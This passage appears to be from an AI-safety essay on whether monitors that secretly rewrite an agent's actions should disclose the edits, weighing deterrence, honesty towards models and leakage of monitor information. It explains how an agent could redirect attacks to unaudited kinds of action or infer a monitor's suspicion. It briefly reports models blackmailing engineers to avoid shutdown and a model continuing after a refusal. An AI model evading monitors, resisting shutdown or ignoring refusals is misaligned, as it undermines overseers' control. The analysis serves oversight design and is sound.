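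Evidence on visible policing supports part of this. *More spending on traffic enforcement could prevent road deaths* (2017), a news item from the American Economic Association, describes a study by Gregory DeAngelo and Benjamin Hansen of Oregon, where budget cuts in 2003 led the state to lay off 35% of its troopers. Road injuries and deaths rose. But the layoffs reduced fines as well as the number of patrol cars in sight, so they can't show how much visibility alone contributes.

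Belgian traffic data come closer to testing the announcements themselves. In East Flanders, the police published the places and approximate times of some radar checks. Eeckhout and colleagues obtained records of all radar checks from 2000 to 2003, which covered 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. The police planned the announcements at least a month ahead, apparently without regard to where people were more inclined to speed, so differences between announced and unannounced checks should mostly reflect the effect of the announcements. The researchers estimated that slightly more enforcement would save lives worth about as much as it cost, which would not be true if drivers had ignored the announced checks.

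### Does this carry over to a model?

The theory gives an overseer a reason to publish its policy, but not to reveal each edit. In Lazear's model, drivers know how many officers there are even when the officers' positions are secret, and the police can deter drivers without showing anyone a ticket.

With the penalty factor $b$ from the inspection games, audits that never miss deter an agent if the chance of an audit is above $1/(1+b)$. Suppose actions fall into ten equally common kinds, and an overseer can audit 20% of all actions. If $b=9$, the threshold is 10%, so the overseer should spread the audits evenly across the kinds and keep secret which actions it picks. If $b=2$, the threshold is 33%, and an even spread deters nothing. The overseer could instead announce that people will audit every action of two kinds, which would make an attempt of either kind pointless.

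But an agent can usually switch to one of the other eight kinds, while a citizen in the example can't change eye color. An announced crackdown would therefore redirect a determined agent's attack more often than prevent it. Announcing one still makes sense if the two targeted kinds are by far the most harmful, such as sending payments and deleting backups.

Deterrence is much harder when the only penalty is having the action replaced. The penalty factor is then zero, so trying is worthwhile unless the monitor catches every attempt. Showing the agent that its actions were edited could even weaken deterrence. If it expected to lose access after one suspicious action, but instead sees a replacement and carries on, it learns that getting caught has little consequence. In OpenAI's July 2026 case, even an open refusal didn't stop the model.

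Overseers could impose heavier consequences, such as ending an agent's access or retraining the model. These would deter an agent only if it knew about them, believed overseers would impose them and cared about avoiding them. A verifiable commitment to audit, as in the inspection games, helps only with belief. Nobody knows whether current models care about such consequences, and a model with no harmful aims doesn't need deterring.

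An overseer may not want to deter an untrusted model completely. Lazear describes a similar conflict for a tax authority with few auditors. Announcing which items it will audit deters more fraud, but secrecy raises more money, because people cheat and then pay fines. If the authority can audit 20 items out of 100, each with $30 of tax due and a $100 fine that includes the tax, it collects $600 with an announcement and $2,000 without one. An overseer who keeps checks secret gains information instead of money. An untrusted model that behaves well only because it expects checks looks the same as one that shares its overseer's aims. A hidden check on an action that can do no real damage may reveal the difference.

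### What developers say about honesty

Developers who want models to believe them have a reason not to falsify their records. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, that it cares about being honest with Claude. It also promises to try to explain its reasoning and to "tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation."

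Anthropic is still deciding how to balance honesty with Claude against its other aims, but it hopes at least to help Claude trust it "when it counts". Its example of a competing aim is testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be too dangerous or impractical to test for real. In published tests of this kind, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

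A hidden edit during real work isn't a test, so that example doesn't clearly cover it. The commitments don't mention monitors either, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the tidying agent needs to know who wrote step 40. It probably does if it has to explain its work to a user. Anthropic also asks Claude not to deceive its overseers, and that honesty would be rather one-sided if they secretly rewrote Claude's actions as a policy. Anthropic is already more open about routine cuts, since its context-editing feature leaves a placeholder where it removes old results.

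In *Being honest with AIs*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Lukas Finnveden makes a practical case for honesty. A developer might one day want to offer a model something in exchange for evidence that its aims differ from the developer's. The model would have little reason to accept an offer it didn't believe, and it would have good reason to doubt the offer because developers control what it reads and often test it with invented situations.

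Even so, Finnveden thinks developers can mislead models about the safety measures that constrain them and still keep their credibility, as long as they are reliably honest about offers and negotiations. He suggests telling some copies of the model about the deception and giving them a chance to object. Someone can therefore take honesty towards models seriously and still accept hidden edits.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough note, describes a policy under which a company would choose a pair of markers, called honesty tags, and promise not to lie intentionally in any text between them. There would be narrow exceptions for training data and some security tests. Only designated staff could use the tags, and the company would log every use and publish a compliance report each quarter. An overseer could still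 edit records as long as nobody used the tags to vouch for them. The tags would also let an overseer credibly tell an agent that a particular record is complete.

In the discussion under *Being honest with AIs*, a reader objected that humanity could never coordinate on such a signal, because it takes only one person to abuse it. The reply was that companies would filter the signal out of what outside users send. Filtering would protect models on the company's own servers, but not copies that other people run.

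Both proposals allow experiments that deceive models, on the grounds that the results are too valuable to give up. Forethought also explains that such experiments are a problem for honesty, because a model that knows developers sometimes invent whole situations could wonder whether the honesty policy itself is part of an invented situation.

There is also a moral argument for showing the changes, which doesn't depend on trust. If models have interests that matter morally, falsifying their records might wrong them even if they never find out. MINT Research's *AI Welfare* discusses a 2025 paper by Long, Sebo and Sims that identifies a tension between AI safety and AI welfare, and lists deception among the standard safety measures involved. Anthropic considers its models' moral status deeply uncertain. Finnveden thinks that deceiving a model about safety measures can be acceptable if the company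 otherwise tries to treat it well, for example by compensating it for harm.

### Between showing and hiding

An overseer can hide a single edit but probably can't hide the practice of editing models' actions, because researchers publish papers about it and later models may train on those papers. A model can therefore have reason to doubt its records even if it never detects an edit. This means an overseer may lose less than it seems by admitting to the practice, and can do so in several ways without marking each edit.

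One option is to warn the agent that its record may contain changes, without saying where. Finnveden recommends something similar for false information in general. He argues that telling a model that some of what it has seen is false, but not which parts, would no longer count as deception and would keep most of the benefit. The warning would help the tidying agent plan, because it could check a folder's recorded location before relying on it. The warning wouldn't teach the agent why the deletion was a mistake. It could help deter harmful actions, but only if the overseer also said what happens to an agent that attempts them.

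The main drawback of a warning is that the agent will look for changes. If a warning raised detection of altered earlier replies by about 26 percentage points, in line with Wang and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.5 would notice about 35% of them instead of 9%. In the example with the strict and lax monitors, average leakage would rise from 0.013 bits per borderline action to about 0.06, assuming no false alarms. That is still far below the 0.21 bits from edits that the agent always sees. An agent that suspects edits might also disown work it did itself and waste time checking it.

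The overseer could also tell the model after the run. It would have to keep the run's record, add a message listing the edits, and send it back to the model. Forethought's draft would have companies keep the prompts and context from situations in which they deceive models, so that they can compensate the models or make deals with them later. Those records would also make this kind of disclosure possible. The agent would learn of the edits too late to use them in its planning, but it could still correct the summary it wrote for its user.

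If the reopened run has no tools, memory file or contact with other agents, it can't use what it learns, but nobody benefits from the correction either. Once the overseer passes the lesson to later runs or trains on the record, both well-meaning and ill-meaning models can learn from it. The overseer could reduce the risk from ill-meaning models by waiting until a different monitor has replaced the old one, when the details will be out of date.

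The overseer can also keep a full record for people and show the model less. After its July 2026 case, OpenAI made it easier for users to inspect the actions taken in long sessions. Its new monitor can also pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. A full record lets users know what happened even if the agent doesn't, and people can use what they find to write better instructions. But it doesn't make the overseer more honest with the model. The model can also learn about an intervention if the user mentions it in the next message, for instance by asking the agent why the monitor stopped it.

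| Approach | Accuracy | Correction | Deterrence | Honesty towards the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn that the record may contain edits, but mark none | Partly, because the agent knows to check | No | Only if the agent also knows the consequences | Mostly |
| Tell the model after the run | Not during the run | Only if later runs or training use it | No | Partly, but late |
| Keep a full record for people only | For people, not the agent | Only through new instructions | Not by itself | No |

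These approaches are compatible, and a warning or a late disclosure only works if people have a full record. Neither corrects the agent while it works, so an overseer who wants to do that has to show it some edits.

It would be safer to choose which edits to explain by the kind of command, before the run starts. If the monitor explains edits that fix honest mistakes but hides those that respond to possible sabotage, an agent that finds an unexplained edit can infer that the monitor was suspicious. The monitor could instead explain every edit to a file move, for example, and never explain an edit to a payment. An agent that found an unexplained edit to a payment would then learn nothing about how suspicious the payment had looked, beyond the fact that the monitor changed it.
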